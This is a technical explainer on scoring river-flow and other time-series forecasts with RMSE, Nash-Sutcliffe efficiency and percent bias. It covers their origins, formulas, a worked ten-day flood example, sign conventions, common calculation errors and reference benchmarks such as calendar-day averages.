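# Scoring point forecasts of time series: root mean square error, Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency and percent bias, and what they assume

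## Point forecasts, their errors, and where the three scores come from

A point forecast is a single predicted value for each step of a time series, such as tomorrow's river flow or next hour's electricity demand, with no estimate of its uncertainty. Root mean square error (RMSE), Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and percent bias (PBIAS) each reduce the comparison between a run of such forecasts and the observations to one number. RMSE is a general statistic used wherever people fit curves to data. NSE and PBIAS became established in hydrology, where the series is typically the daily flow of a river past a gauging station, and most of what researchers know about how these two scores behave comes from rivers. The arithmetic is the same for other kinds of series.

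All three scores start from the error at each time step, which is the forecast minus the observation. If the forecast was 52 cubic metres per second and the river carried 40, the error is +12 and the forecast was too high. Many hydrologists subtract the forecast from the observation instead, which flips the sign of percent bias (PBIAS). Observations can be inaccurate too. Moriasi, Arnold and colleagues (2007), in *Model Evaluation Guidelines for Systematic Quantification of Accuracy in Watershed Simulations*, point out that most studies of catchments (areas of land that drain to a given point on a river) attribute the whole error to the model and treat the measurements as exact, which they rarely are.

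A river forecast normally comes from a model that the modeller first has to fit. Some of the model's parameters represent abstract properties of the catchment that nobody can measure in the field. *Toward improved calibration of hydrologic models* (Gupta, Sorooshian and Yapo, 1998) describes how the modeller adjusts these by trial and error until the output matches the historical record. This is called calibration, and the part of the record used for it is the calibration period. The test period, which hydrologists more often call the validation period, is a separate part of the record on which the modeller runs the model with the same parameters.

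The separation matters because models are often fitted to the same scores that are later reported as results. In the 1980s the US National Weather Service used a program that automatically varied the parameters of its soil-moisture model, most commonly to minimize daily RMSE. NOAA's *Multilevel Calibration Strategy for Complex Hydrologic Simulation Models* (1989), a report by the hydrologist Larry Brazil, describes the procedure. On a fixed set of observations, the parameters with the lowest RMSE also have the highest NSE, so a good NSE for the calibration period mostly shows that the search worked. Gupta and colleagues fitted the same model separately to each of 40 years of flow on the Leaf River in Mississippi. The best parameters varied so much from year to year that they saw no easy way to choose one set, and they warned that a set that gave excellent forecasts in one year might give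 very poor ones in another.

A test period offers only partial protection. In *Status of automatic calibration for hydrologic models* (1999), the same three hydrologists concluded that splitting a record in two does not reliably reveal that a model has diverged, and they called for more robust criteria. *HydroTuring* (2026), which introduces a test of the physics inside hydrological models, similarly cautions that a score from one record is weak evidence about other rivers, periods or climates.

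### Forecasts and simulations

A flood forecaster predicting Thursday's flow on Monday needs a rainfall forecast for Tuesday and Wednesday, and any errors in it carry over into the flow forecast. The forecaster also has Monday's gauge reading. If the model has been running 10 percent too high for the past week, the forecaster can lower the flow forecast before issuing it.

Hydrological papers mostly report simulations rather than forecasts. The modeller takes a rainfall-runoff model, which converts rainfall and evaporation into river flow, and runs it over past years using the rainfall that gauges recorded. The modeller then compares the simulated flow with the measured flow. Some authors call this a hindcast, though that word can also mean a true forecast re-run for a past date. Most published NSE values describe simulations, including those in the tables that Moriasi and colleagues collected,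 which cover the calibration and validation periods of catchment models.

Simulating river flow is easier than forecasting it in one respect, because the rainfall is known, and harder in another, because the model is not corrected toward the observed flow when it drifts. A model with an NSE of 0.8 in simulation could therefore score higher or lower on three-day forecasts.

The division goes back to *River Flow Forecasting Through Conceptual Models Part I* (Nash and Sutcliffe, 1970), the paper that introduced NSE. Nash and Sutcliffe wrote that routine flood forecasting needs both a model that turns rainfall and other inputs into discharge and a method for continuously correcting the forecast from the errors of earlier forecasts. They thought researchers could study the two separately, and they confined themselves to the model, so they devised NSE for simulations despite the word "forecasting"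 in their title.

Weather services score forecasts by lead time, the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it refers to. The US weather service's verification page, NOAA's *Grid-to-Grid*, lets users step through lead times and see the score at each. A standard for long-range forecasts on the site of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, states a preference for results at two or more lead times. A simulation has no lead time, so readers should assume that an NSE value reported without one describes a simulation unless the paper shows otherwise.

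The purpose also changes how much a given error matters, even when the formula stays the same. Schaefli and Gupta (2007) remark that a 10 percent bias may be unacceptable in a study of how climate change will alter a river's discharge, but of less concern in real-time flood forecasting. This is probably because, as noted above, a forecaster with a live gauge can remove a steady offset, while someone estimating flows for the 2080s has no measurements to check against.

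Each of the three scores needs only two columns of numbers, so the calculation is the same for both kinds of series. "Forecast" can therefore mean either kind, except where the difference affects the result.

### Accuracy, bias and skill

Specialists in forecast verification distinguish several qualities that people tend to confuse in everyday speech. The vocabulary comes largely from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, and the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an expert group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, explains it for practitioners. Accuracy is the level of agreement between forecasts and observations, so smaller errors mean greater accuracy. Bias describes only how the mean forecast compares with the mean observation. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as random chance. Murphy listed nine such qualities,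 including association, the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and observations.

RMSE measures accuracy as the square root of the average squared error, in the units of the data. PBIAS measures bias as the sum of the errors, expressed as a percentage of the sum of the observations. Zero is the ideal value for both. For river flow, PBIAS is the percentage error in the total volume of water. A forecast can have a PBIAS of zero and still be useless, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a flood forecast that is 50 units too low one day and 50 too high the next has no bias over the two days.

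Brazil's report for the Weather Service includes a case in which percent bias and RMSE favour different models. He compared two versions of the service's soil-moisture model on Bird Creek, a catchment of about 2,340 square kilometres in Oklahoma, over the water years 1956 to 1962. The observed mean flow was 16.32 cubic metres per second. The original version averaged 15.32, a percent bias of −6.12, and the rewritten version averaged 16.02, a percent bias of −1.84. Yet the original had the slightly smaller daily RMSE, 18.61 against 18.82, and the smaller mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the errors ignoring sign), 5.99 against 6.37. The rewritten version estimated total flow over the seven years more accurately, but daily flow slightly less accurately. Which version is better depends on whether the user needs the total volume, as when filling a reservoir, or the daily flow, as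 when issuing flood warnings.

The same case shows why RMSE is hard to interpret alone. The RMSE was larger than the mean flow, yet the simulated and observed daily flows had a correlation of 0.97. Bird Creek drains mostly semi-arid grassland, where a few storms can dominate a year's flow, so an error of 18 cubic metres per second means something different there than on a steady, spring-fed river. Schaefli and Gupta argue more generally that measures built on squared errors make sense only beside a reference value.

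Of the three scores, only NSE is a skill score, meaning that it measures a forecast against a reference. It compares the forecast's mean squared error with the mean squared error of forecasting the observed average at every step. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 means the forecast is as accurate as the average, and a negative value means it is worse. On many rivers the observed average is easy to beat, so it may not be a sensible reference.

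PBIAS is not a relative measure of this sort, even though it is a percentage, because it divides by an amount of water and uses no rival forecast. Moriasi and colleagues accordingly class PBIAS and RMSE as error indices and put NSE in a different category. They also give a practical reason for reporting a bias measure alongside a squared-error measure. Citing earlier work on calibration, they warn that tuning a model for the smallest RMSE may reduce the scatter of the errors but produce a considerable bias.

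### Three separate origins

RMSE comes from the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 and Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1809, both for fitting astronomical orbits to imperfect measurements. The method picks the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared discrepancies. Dividing that sum by the number of observations and taking the square root gives the RMSE, a typical error in the original units. Hydrologists took the squared-error criterion from regression. Nash and Sutcliffe wrote that linear regression analysis suggests a sum-of-squares criterion for the disagreement between computed and observed discharge. In 1998 Gupta and colleagues called the mean squared error by far the most popular measure for calibrating hydrological models. They added that it suits measurement errors that are uncorrelated and have constant variance, or errors about which the modeller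 knows nothing.

NSE started as a tool for building models. Nash, at University College Galway, and Sutcliffe, at Britain's Institute of Hydrology, complained that their colleagues had no agreed method for developing and testing models, and did not always present results in a way that let others compare the efficiency of different models. They started with the sum of squared differences between computed and observed discharge. They then calculated the same sum for the case with no model, using the mean observed discharge in place of every computed value, and called this the initial variance. They defined a model's efficiency as the proportion of the initial variance that it accounted for, and wrote it R², by analogy with the coefficient of determination in regression.

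Nash and Sutcliffe wanted the efficiency, R², to guide model building. They proposed that a modeller start with a simple model, optimise its parameters, measure R², add one part, and measure again. The new part is worth keeping if it removes enough of the remaining variance, and they defined a second index, r², as the share it removes. If a model accounts for 80 percent of the initial variance and a new snowmelt routine raises this to 85, the routine has removed a quarter of the remainder. Modellers could also use R² to compare rival models of similar complexity. Nash and Sutcliffe would have liked a significance test for both indices but could not supply one, partly because a snowmelt routine affects the output on only a few occasions, and its score depends on far fewer independent events than there are days in the record. They offered no threshold for a good value.

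Murphy described the same construction for weather forecasts in 1988, in *Skill scores based on the mean square error*. He defined several scores that compare the mean square error of a forecast with that of a climatological reference, which is some average of the weather. He used samples of operational forecasts of minimum temperature and probability of precipitation to estimate the typical size of the scores' components. When the reference is the mean of the observations in the sample, Murphy's score is the same as NSE. Weather services still use such scores. For single-value forecasts, the long-range standard on the Met Office's site includes the mean square error of the forecasts, the mean square error of climatology and the skill score calculated from them.

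The origin of PBIAS is the least clear of the three. The usual citation is the 1999 paper by Gupta, Sorooshian and Yapo on automatic calibration, which Moriasi and colleagues also credit, but percentage measures of volume error are older. Brazil's Bird Creek comparison, in a report from ten years earlier, has a row headed "Percent bias", and he defines bias as the sum of simulated minus observed flows divided by the sum of observed flows. Cavadias and Morin (1985), in *Approximate confidence intervals for numerical verification criteria used in hydrological models*, studied the criteria from an international comparison of snowmelt models. One of these was the mean error divided by the mean observed flow, which is the same ratio because the number of time steps cancels.

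The sign of percent bias changed as later papers adopted it. Brazil subtracted the observation from the simulation, so a positive bias meant that the model simulated too much water. When Gupta and colleagues listed the Weather Service's criteria in 1998, with Brazil's dissertation as their source, they printed the bias as observed minus simulated and left out the division. Moriasi and colleagues kept that order, so in their widely cited version a positive PBIAS means that the model underestimates. If errors are defined as forecast minus observation, a positive bias means overforecasting, as it did for Brazil. Anyone who reads a PBIAS of +12 in a hydrology paper therefore has to check which way the author subtracted.

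### How NSE became the standard

Nash and Sutcliffe tentatively proposed their efficiency (NSE) as a basis for discussion in *River flow forecasting through conceptual models part I*. The publisher's page now lists more than 18,000 works that cite the paper, and Schaefli and Gupta describe NSE as part of hydrologists' everyday jargon.

Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of what happened in between in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, which looks at social causes. As computers grew more powerful, hydrological models multiplied, and so did the measures for judging them, until the field needed to settle on a few. In 1990, by their dating, a committee recommended NSE together with two other metrics. (Later authors usually cite a 1993 report, *Criteria for Evaluation of Watershed Models*, by a task committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers.)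 One of the main developers of SWAT, a very widely used catchment model, then adopted only NSE from the recommendation. Melsen and colleagues conclude that the score owes its position more to tradition than to any demonstration that it is technically better.

The 2007 guidelines fit this account well, because their reasoning favored measures already in wide use. Moriasi and colleagues, whose second author, Jeffrey Arnold, is a principal developer of SWAT, recommended NSE mainly because earlier reviews, including the 1993 report, had recommended it and because many published values were available for comparison. They passed over a modified NSE, which is less sensitive to extreme values, because few people had used it. They also passed over a score that uses a persistence forecast (the last observed value, carried forward) as its reference. They reported that this score could clearly expose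 poor models, but noted that little published work was available to provide a range of values.

There was also some technical support for NSE. Moriasi and colleagues cite a 1991 study that found it the best objective function for reflecting the overall fit of a hydrograph, the plot of flow against time. But that is one result, and Gupta and colleagues wrote in 1998 that more than two decades of work had not clearly shown any objective function to be better suited to calibration than another. On that evidence, Melsen and colleagues seem right that NSE was a reasonable choice among several and became standard partly through habit.

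Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) probably did not spread on merit alone, because neighbouring sciences with the same problem rarely use it. Melsen, Puy and Saltelli (2024), in *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models*, searched the literature and reported that NSE does not appear in adjacent research fields. Duc and Sawada (2022), in *A signal processing-based interpretation of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency*, say only that it is not common in the other environmental sciences, and they suggest that one reason is the lack of a clear account of what it means. Their wording is safer, since some papers in geophysics and atmospheric science do report NSE values. Meteorologists had Murphy's skill score for the same job, so it was mainly the name NSE that was confined to hydrology.

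Hydrologists have started to argue about whether to keep NSE. *HydroTuring* still lists it as one of the field's two standard scores, next to the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), a later score that combines correlation, variability and the mean. In 2025 Williams argued that both scores mix up a model's accuracy with the river's variability, and that hydrologists should go back to plain error measures such as RMSE and MAE. In *Comment on Williams (2025)* (2026), Clark and colleagues agreed that modellers often report the scores without interpreting them critically, but disagreed that dropping skill scores would help.

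## Calculating the three scores, with a worked example

Williams's proposal to return from NSE to RMSE would not change which of two models scores better on a single river record, because both scores are calculated from the same squared errors. PBIAS uses the unsquared errors, which is how it could rank the models differently from RMSE on Bird Creek.

In the formulas below, f is the forecast at one time step, o is the observation, ō is the mean of the observations and n is the number of time steps. Σ means the sum over all time steps.

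MSE = Σ(f − o)² / n

RMSE = √MSE

NSE = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / Σ(o − ō)²

PBIAS = 100 × Σ(f − o) / Σo

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction in the NSE formula by n turns the top into the MSE. The bottom becomes the variance of the observations, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. So:

NSE = 1 − MSE / variance of the observations

The variance is the MSE of forecasting ō at every step. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) gives the definition in this form, as 1 minus the ratio of two MSEs.

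RSR is a rearrangement of the same quantities. Moriasi and colleagues introduced it in 2007 because modellers agreed that a lower RMSE is better, but almost nobody had published a rule for what counts as low. The one guideline they found, by Singh and colleagues in 2004, treated an RMSE below half the standard deviation of the observations as low. Moriasi and colleagues turned this into a ratio, RMSE divided by the standard deviation. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, squaring RSR gives MSE divided by variance, which is 1 − NSE. Therefore:

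RSR = √(1 − NSE)

An RSR of 0.5 is equivalent to an NSE of 0.75. The 2007 guidelines recommend reporting both, but the second adds no information.

The identity is exact only when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n. *Hydrological Evaluation Metrics and Goodness-of-Fit Summaries* (Parida, 2026), the manual for the R package hydroeval, defines RSR as the RMSE divided by the standard deviation from R's built-in function, which uses n − 1. This makes RSR about 5 percent smaller than the formula above for ten observations, and about 0.1 percent smaller for a year of daily values.

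| Score | Units | Range | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | those of the data | 0 upward | 0 |
| MAE | those of the data | 0 upward | 0 |
| NSE | none | no lower limit, up to 1 | 1 |
| RSR | none | 0 upward | 0 |
| PBIAS | percent | −100 upward, if neither series can go below zero | 0 |

PBIAS has a lower limit for river flow because the lowest possible forecast is zero flow, which makes the errors add up to minus the observed total, but it has no upper limit because a forecast can be too high by any amount.

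Only RMSE and MAE depend on the units. Converting both series from cubic metres per second to cubic feet per second multiplies every error, and therefore both scores, by 35.3, while NSE, RSR and PBIAS stay the same. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) gives this dependence on scale as the reason users of forecasts tend to prefer relative measures.

For a fixed set of observations, the variance is constant, so the model with the lowest RMSE always has the highest NSE. Chen (2026) proves this in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between RMSE and NSE Across Evaluation Scenarios* and shows that models tied on one score are also tied on the other. NSE is linear in MSE but not in RMSE. Halving a model's RMSE cuts the gap between its NSE and the perfect score of 1 to a quarter, so an NSE of 0.6 would rise to 0.9.

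### A ten-day flood

The table covers ten days of a small flood, with flows in cubic metres per second (m³/s). Forecast A is close on most days but misses the height of the peak. Forecast B gets the peak exactly right but is off by 3 m³/s on each of the other days.

| Day | Observed | Squared distance from mean | A | Error of A | Squared | B | Error of B | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
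| 1 | 10 | 64 | 11 | +1 | 1 | 13 | +3 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 | 11 | +1 | 1 | 13 | +3 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 13 | +1 | 1 | 15 | +3 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 18 | +2 | 4 | 19 | +3 | 9 |
| 5 | 40 | 484 | 30 | −10 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 32 | 196 | 30 | −2 | 4 | 29 | −3 | 9 |
| 7 | 22 | 16 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 19 | −3 | 9 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 13 | −3 | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 64 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
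| Sum | 180 | 968 | 173 | −7 | 111 | 177 | −3 | 81 |

The observations add up to 180, so their mean is 18 m³/s. Their squared differences from 18 add up to 968, which gives a variance of 96.8 and a standard deviation of 9.84 m³/s.

For forecast A, the squared errors add up to 111. The MSE is 11.1 and the RMSE is its square root, 3.33 m³/s. The NSE is 1 − 111/968, or 0.885. The unsquared errors add up to −7, so the PBIAS is 100 × (−7)/180, or −3.9 percent, which means forecast A was slightly too low overall.

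The squared errors of forecast B add up to 81, which gives an RMSE of 2.85 m³/s and an NSE of 0.916. Its PBIAS is −1.7 percent. The table below adds MAE, RSR and, for comparison, a forecast of 18 m³/s every day.

| Forecast | RMSE | NSE | RSR | PBIAS | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.33 | 0.885 | 0.34 | −3.9% | 1.7 |
| B | 2.85 | 0.916 | 0.29 | −1.7% | 2.7 |
| 18 every day | 9.84 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 8.0 |

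B scores better than A on all three measures, but its typical error is larger, with an MAE of 2.7 m³/s against 1.7 for A. On four days A was exactly right while B was 3 m³/s too low. A does worse on RMSE and NSE because of day 5. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones, so that day accounts for 100 of the 111 in A's sum of squared errors. If A had forecast 32 m³/s for the peak instead of 30, the sum would have been 75, and A would have beaten B on both scores with its other nine forecasts unchanged.

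B's PBIAS, by contrast, is small because its errors of +3 on the first four days cancel most of its errors of −3 on the last five. The constant forecast of 18 is the extreme case, because its errors cancel completely and its PBIAS is zero even though it gives no information about the flood.

RMSE can never be smaller than MAE, so a reported RMSE below the matching MAE must be a mistake. This is because MSE minus the square of MAE equals the variance of the absolute errors, which cannot be negative. RMSE and MAE are close when the errors are all of similar size, as with B, and far apart when a few are much larger than the rest, as with A. *When Error Metrics Contradict* (2026) identifies a paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review* that reported RMSE values below the matching MAE values, next to results from other studies that did not have this mistake.

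An NSE above 1 is also impossible, but a plot legend in the tutorial for hydroGOF, an R package that hydrologists use for these calculations, shows an NSE of 1.03 (Zambrano-Bigiarini, 2024, *Goodness-of-fit measures to compare observed and simulated time series with hydroGOF*). A few lines later, the package's own NSE function gives 0.874 for the same data. The legend's labels have evidently slipped by one place, so each value from the fourth onward has the wrong label. The "PBIAS = 35.5", which would not have looked odd alone, is really the RMSE as a percentage of the standard deviation, and the true PBIAS of 31.6 is labelled RSR.

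### Matching the two series

Every formula above assumes that each forecast is paired with the observation for the same moment. Dates are easily misaligned, for example when a file lists forecasts by the day of issue and observations by the day they describe. Suppose a forecaster predicted the ten-day flood perfectly, but each forecast is dated one day late. On the nine days where the series overlap, the RMSE is 9.5 m³/s and the NSE is 0.09. The PBIAS is exactly zero because the observed and forecast totals are equal, so it does not reveal the error.

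If the gauge fails on day 5, the sound procedure is to drop that day from both series. hydroGOF does this by default, and Parida's hydroeval lets the user choose between dropping the pair and stopping with an error. eWater's river-modelling software, Source, also uses only overlapping data unless the user asks for all of it, and eWater advises caution with the results of that option. In the ten-day example, if day 5 is missing from the observations but kept in forecast A, the forecast total is 173 against an observed total of 140, an apparent PBIAS of +24 percent. On the nine matched days, PBIAS is +2 percent.

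Dropping the pair keeps the arithmetic correct, but the score then covers only the remaining days. Without day 5, forecast A has an NSE of 0.974 and B has 0.812, so the ranking reverses. Floods can damage gauges, so the missing days may well be the ones that would have determined the ranking. Scoring A on nine days and B on ten would also be unfair, so a comparison of two forecasts should use only the time steps for which both forecasts and the observation exist.

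Chen shows that when each model has its own test data, one can have both the larger RMSE and the larger NSE, which is impossible on shared data. If the second data set is the first with an equal number of new observations added, this can happen only if the combined record has a higher variance than the original. In Chen's earlier work on flow velocity in Yufeng No. 2, a mountain stream in Taiwan, one model was worse than another on both scores, but when data from later months became available it had the better NSE and still the worse RMSE. To show how this happens, Chen took predictions for that stream with an RMSE of 0.047 metres per second and an NSE of 0.519, and added artificial observations that were more spread out, with prediction errors of the same overall size. The RMSE stayed the same and the NSE rose to 0.619.

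Chen is right that the choice of test data cannot inflate RMSE in this way, because RMSE is not divided by the variance, but RMSE still depends on the test period. Moriasi and colleagues report a 1999 finding that daily RMSE was higher in wetter years, so a modeller could lower it by testing on a dry year.

Missing values are sometimes recorded as a code such as −999. Software that skips marked gaps will treat this code as a real flow. If the observation for day 10 reads −999, forecast A gets an RMSE of 319 m³/s, which is absurd enough to notice. Its NSE becomes −0.09, which looks like the score of an ordinary bad forecast, because the false value inflates the variance of the observations along with the errors.

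Two more mistakes produce no error message. The first is passing the two series in the wrong order, since hydroGOF's functions take the simulated series first and hydroeval's take the observed series first. Swapping them leaves the RMSE unchanged but changes the denominators of the other two scores. Forecast A would have an NSE of 0.789 instead of 0.885, and a PBIAS of +4.0 percent instead of −3.9. The second mistake is using the wrong mean in the NSE formula. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a paper on streamflow prediction, specifies the mean of the observations over the evaluation period. Reusing the mean from the calibration period always gives an NSE at least as high, because the evaluation-period mean is the constant that makes the denominator smallest. With a mean of 14 instead of 18, forecast A would score 0.902.

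### The sign of percent bias

Forecast A's PBIAS is −3.9 percent when calculated as forecast minus observation. hydroGOF's *Percent Bias* page uses this order, so a positive value means overestimation. Moriasi and colleagues subtract the forecast from the observation instead, which gives +3.9 percent. A modeller who confuses the two conventions will correct the model in the wrong direction.

Citations and manuals don't always settle which convention a number follows. Moriasi and colleagues cite the 1999 paper by Gupta, Sorooshian and Yapo for the rule that positive means underestimation, while Parida cites the same paper for the opposite rule. The eWater manual states that the model underestimates when the relative bias is below zero and also when it is above zero, which must be a slip. The scale can also differ. RTI International's *TEEHR Metrics* (2024), a list of formulas for evaluating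 hydrological forecasts, defines relative bias with the forecast first, but as a fraction rather than a percentage, so forecast A would score −0.039.

Entering the observations 1 to 10 and the forecasts 2 to 11 shows which sign convention a program uses for percent bias. Every forecast is one unit too high, so the program returns +18.2 if it subtracts the observation from the forecast and −18.2 if it subtracts the forecast from the observation.

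Readers can also sometimes infer the order of subtraction from a published value. Moriasi and colleagues collected 82 values of PBIAS for daily streamflow in validation periods, ranging from −155.6 to +47.18. If the source of the lowest value had subtracted the observations from the simulation, −155.6 would mean that the model had simulated a negative volume of water. The source must therefore have subtracted the simulation from the observations, and its model simulated more than two and a half times the observed flow.

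### When a score is undefined or meaningless

NSE is undefined when all the observations are the same, because the formula divides by their variance, which is zero. This happens when a river is dry throughout the test period or a gauge sticks at one reading. In this case Parida's package stops with an error, but RMSE and MAE can still be calculated.

Observations that barely vary are more troublesome, because the program still returns a number. Suppose a spring flows at 10.0 m³/s for nine days and 10.1 on the tenth, and a forecast is 0.1 too high every day. The forecast is always within about 1 percent of the truth, but its NSE is about −10 because forecasting the mean would be even more accurate.

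PBIAS is undefined when the observations add up to zero, as they do for a river that stayed dry. When the total is small, a modest error in volume becomes a large percentage. This may partly explain the finding, which Moriasi and colleagues repeat from the 1999 work, that the PBIAS of models calibrated by different automatic methods varied more in dry years than in wet ones.

Outside hydrology, the total can be close to zero because positive and negative values cancel, which makes the percentage almost arbitrary. This can happen with tide heights measured from mean sea level and with flows of electricity along a cable that carries power in both directions.

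PBIAS has a further problem with temperatures, because the zero point of the Celsius scale is a convention. If the observed mean for a month is 2 °C and the forecasts average 1 °C too warm, the PBIAS is +50 percent in Celsius, about +5 percent in Fahrenheit and +0.4 percent in kelvin. If the observed mean is −2 °C, the same warm error gives a PBIAS of −50 percent in Celsius, which would normally mean that the forecasts are too low. NSE is the same on all three scales, because it depends only on differences between values. For temperatures, forecasters should report the mean error in degrees instead of PBIAS.

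The same problem arises with river flows if the modeller takes logarithms first, as hydroGOF allows. Changing the unit of flow adds a constant to every logarithm, which shifts the zero point. In the 2024 tutorial, Zambrano-Bigiarini calculates a PBIAS of 18.8 percent on the logarithms of flows in m³/s. In litres per second, the same data would give a PBIAS below 5 percent.

### NSE and the squared correlation

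Nash and Sutcliffe wrote their efficiency as R², but many scientists use the same symbol for a different quantity, the square of the Pearson correlation coefficient, which measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. The correlation is perfect if the points lie on any rising straight line. Moriasi and colleagues describe NSE as a measure of fit to the line on which forecast equals observation, and they warn that correlation is insensitive to forecasts that are off by a constant amount or a constant factor. If a forecaster predicted twice the observed flow on each day of the ten-day flood, the squared correlation would be 1, but the NSE would be −3.35 and the PBIAS +100 percent.

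Confusing squared correlation with NSE can change which forecast ranks higher. Forecast A has a squared correlation of 0.946 and forecast B has 0.917, but B has the higher NSE. A's flows rise and fall in closer proportion to the observed flows than B's do, but they rise too little, and squared correlation does not measure that shortfall.

Some software uses the name R² for the squared correlation, and some uses it for NSE. In the current edition of the hydroGOF tutorial, *Goodness-of-fit measures to compare observed and simulated time series with hydroGOF*, Zambrano-Bigiarini (2026) builds an artificial simulation from the daily flows of the Ega River in Spain from 1961 to 1970, adding random amounts averaging 10 m³/s to the first half of the record and leaving the rest equal to the observations. The correlation is 0.970, which squares to 0.940, but the package's R2 function returns 0.874,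 identical to the NSE to seven decimal places. According to hydroGOF's *Coefficient of determination* page, its R2 can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which a squared correlation cannot do. The r_squared function in hydroeval, another R package, does return the squared correlation, so it would give 0.940 for the same data. Parida warns that it is "not interchangeable" with NSE.

The squared correlation is never lower than the NSE. It equals the NSE the forecast would have after the straight-line correction that best fits the observations. If a paper reports "R² = 0.90" without defining R², readers can therefore conclude only that the NSE was at most 0.90.

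## What a Nash-Sutcliffe value is measured against

An NSE of 0.90 means that the forecast's mean squared error is one tenth of that from forecasting the observed mean at every step. How impressive that is depends on how poor a forecast the mean would have been, which varies greatly between rivers.

The mean in the formula is the mean of the scored observations. A forecaster predicting next year's flows does not know next year's average, so any constant forecast would have to come from earlier years. The mean of the scored observations has the lowest MSE of any constant, so the reference in NSE is at least as hard to beat as any constant the forecaster could have chosen beforehand.

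The mean of the observed flows is easy to beat on a river with strong seasons. Where snowmelt feeds the river, the flow is low all winter and high every June, so a constant forecast is too high for months and then too low for months. Using last year's record as the forecast would usually do better. On a river whose flow stays near a steady level, the mean is a good forecast, and a model has to reproduce the small daily changes to beat it.

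For this reason Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, asked modellers to name a suitable reference in every study and score it alongside the model. In earlier work on high mountain catchments, Schaefli and other colleagues had reached NSE values above 0.9 just by trying random settings of seven model parameters. Using the average flow for each calendar day as the prediction, without a model, reached 0.85.

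### Skill against any reference

The general formula replaces the observed mean with whatever reference forecast the modeller chooses:

Skill = 1 − MSE of the forecast / MSE of the reference forecast

Schaefli and Gupta call this the benchmark efficiency. A skill of 0.6 means the forecast's MSE is 60 percent smaller than the reference's, and a negative skill means the reference was more accurate.

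Readers can often work out the skill of a published model themselves. If a paper gives the NSE of both the model and the reference on the same observations, dividing both MSEs by the variance of those observations turns the formula into:

Skill = (NSE of the forecast − NSE of the reference) / (1 − NSE of the reference)

Nash and Sutcliffe calculated r², their index for a new model part, the same way, using the model without that part as the reference.

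### Calendar-day averages

The simplest reference for a seasonal river is the calendar-day average. Its forecast for 14 June, for example, is the mean flow on that date over all the years of record. Nash, with Garrick and Cunnane, proposed it in 1978 as a standard for rainfall-runoff models, and the World Meteorological Organization recommended it in 1986 for comparing snowmelt models. Schaefli and Gupta applied it to three Alpine rivers that Schaefli had modelled in earlier work.

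| River | NSE of the model | NSE of the calendar-day average | Skill of the model against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhone | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Lonza | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Drance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The last column applies the formula above to the two NSE columns. Schaefli and Gupta print lower benchmark efficiencies of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.22, which do not match the NSE values beside them. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because it could only move the skill for the Rhone between 0.61 and 0.69. The paper's other benchmark efficiencies agree with the formula, so the error is probably limited to that column of the paper. Both sets of values put the rivers in the same order.

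The model's NSE was about equally high on all three rivers, and highest on the Rhone. Compared with the calendar-day average, the model did best on the Lonza, while on the Drance it reduced the squared error by little more than a third. Schaefli and Gupta also express the gain as a percentage of the calendar-day average's NSE, which is 13 percent on the Rhone. This understates the improvement, since the model's MSE there was almost two thirds lower than the average's.

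A calendar-day average that includes the year being scored contains some hindsight, as the mean in NSE does. With ten years of record, a tenth of each average comes from the value it has to predict. Leaving that year out makes every error 10/9 as large and the MSE 1.23 times as large, so an NSE of 0.50 for the average would drop to 0.38. With 30 years of record, it would drop only to 0.46.

Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, made this correction at 20,338 river gauges around the world, predicting each year from all the others. The calendar-day average had a median NSE of 0.11, so on most rivers it is only a little better than the mean. Its NSE was above 0.5 at 10 percent of the gauges, mostly in the tropics, in high mountains and near the poles.

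### What a high score on a seasonal river can hide

Ruzzante and colleagues then examined which parts of the flow models predict well on such rivers. They split each flow record into three series that add up to the original. The seasonal part is the average flow for each calendar day. They subtracted it and used a Fourier transform to express the remainder as a sum of waves of different lengths. Waves longer than six months form the year-to-year part, which includes the effect of an unusually wet summer. Shorter waves form the irregular part, which comes mostly from individual storms.

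The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the flow. The squared errors of a simulation split in the same way. If w is the share of the variance that belongs to a part, then:

NSE = w(seasonal) × NSE(seasonal) + w(year-to-year) × NSE(year-to-year) + w(irregular) × NSE(irregular)

Each NSE on the right compares one part of the simulation with the same part of the observations. The calendar-day average reproduces the seasonal part perfectly and captures none of the other two, so its NSE without the leave-one-out correction equals the seasonal share of the variance.

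Suppose that 80 percent of a river's variance is seasonal, 5 percent year-to-year and 15 percent irregular. A model has an NSE of 0.98 on the seasonal part, 0.40 on the irregular part and 0 on the year-to-year part, where it does no better than assuming that every year is the same. Its overall NSE is 0.84. Simulating the differences between years perfectly would raise that by only 0.05.

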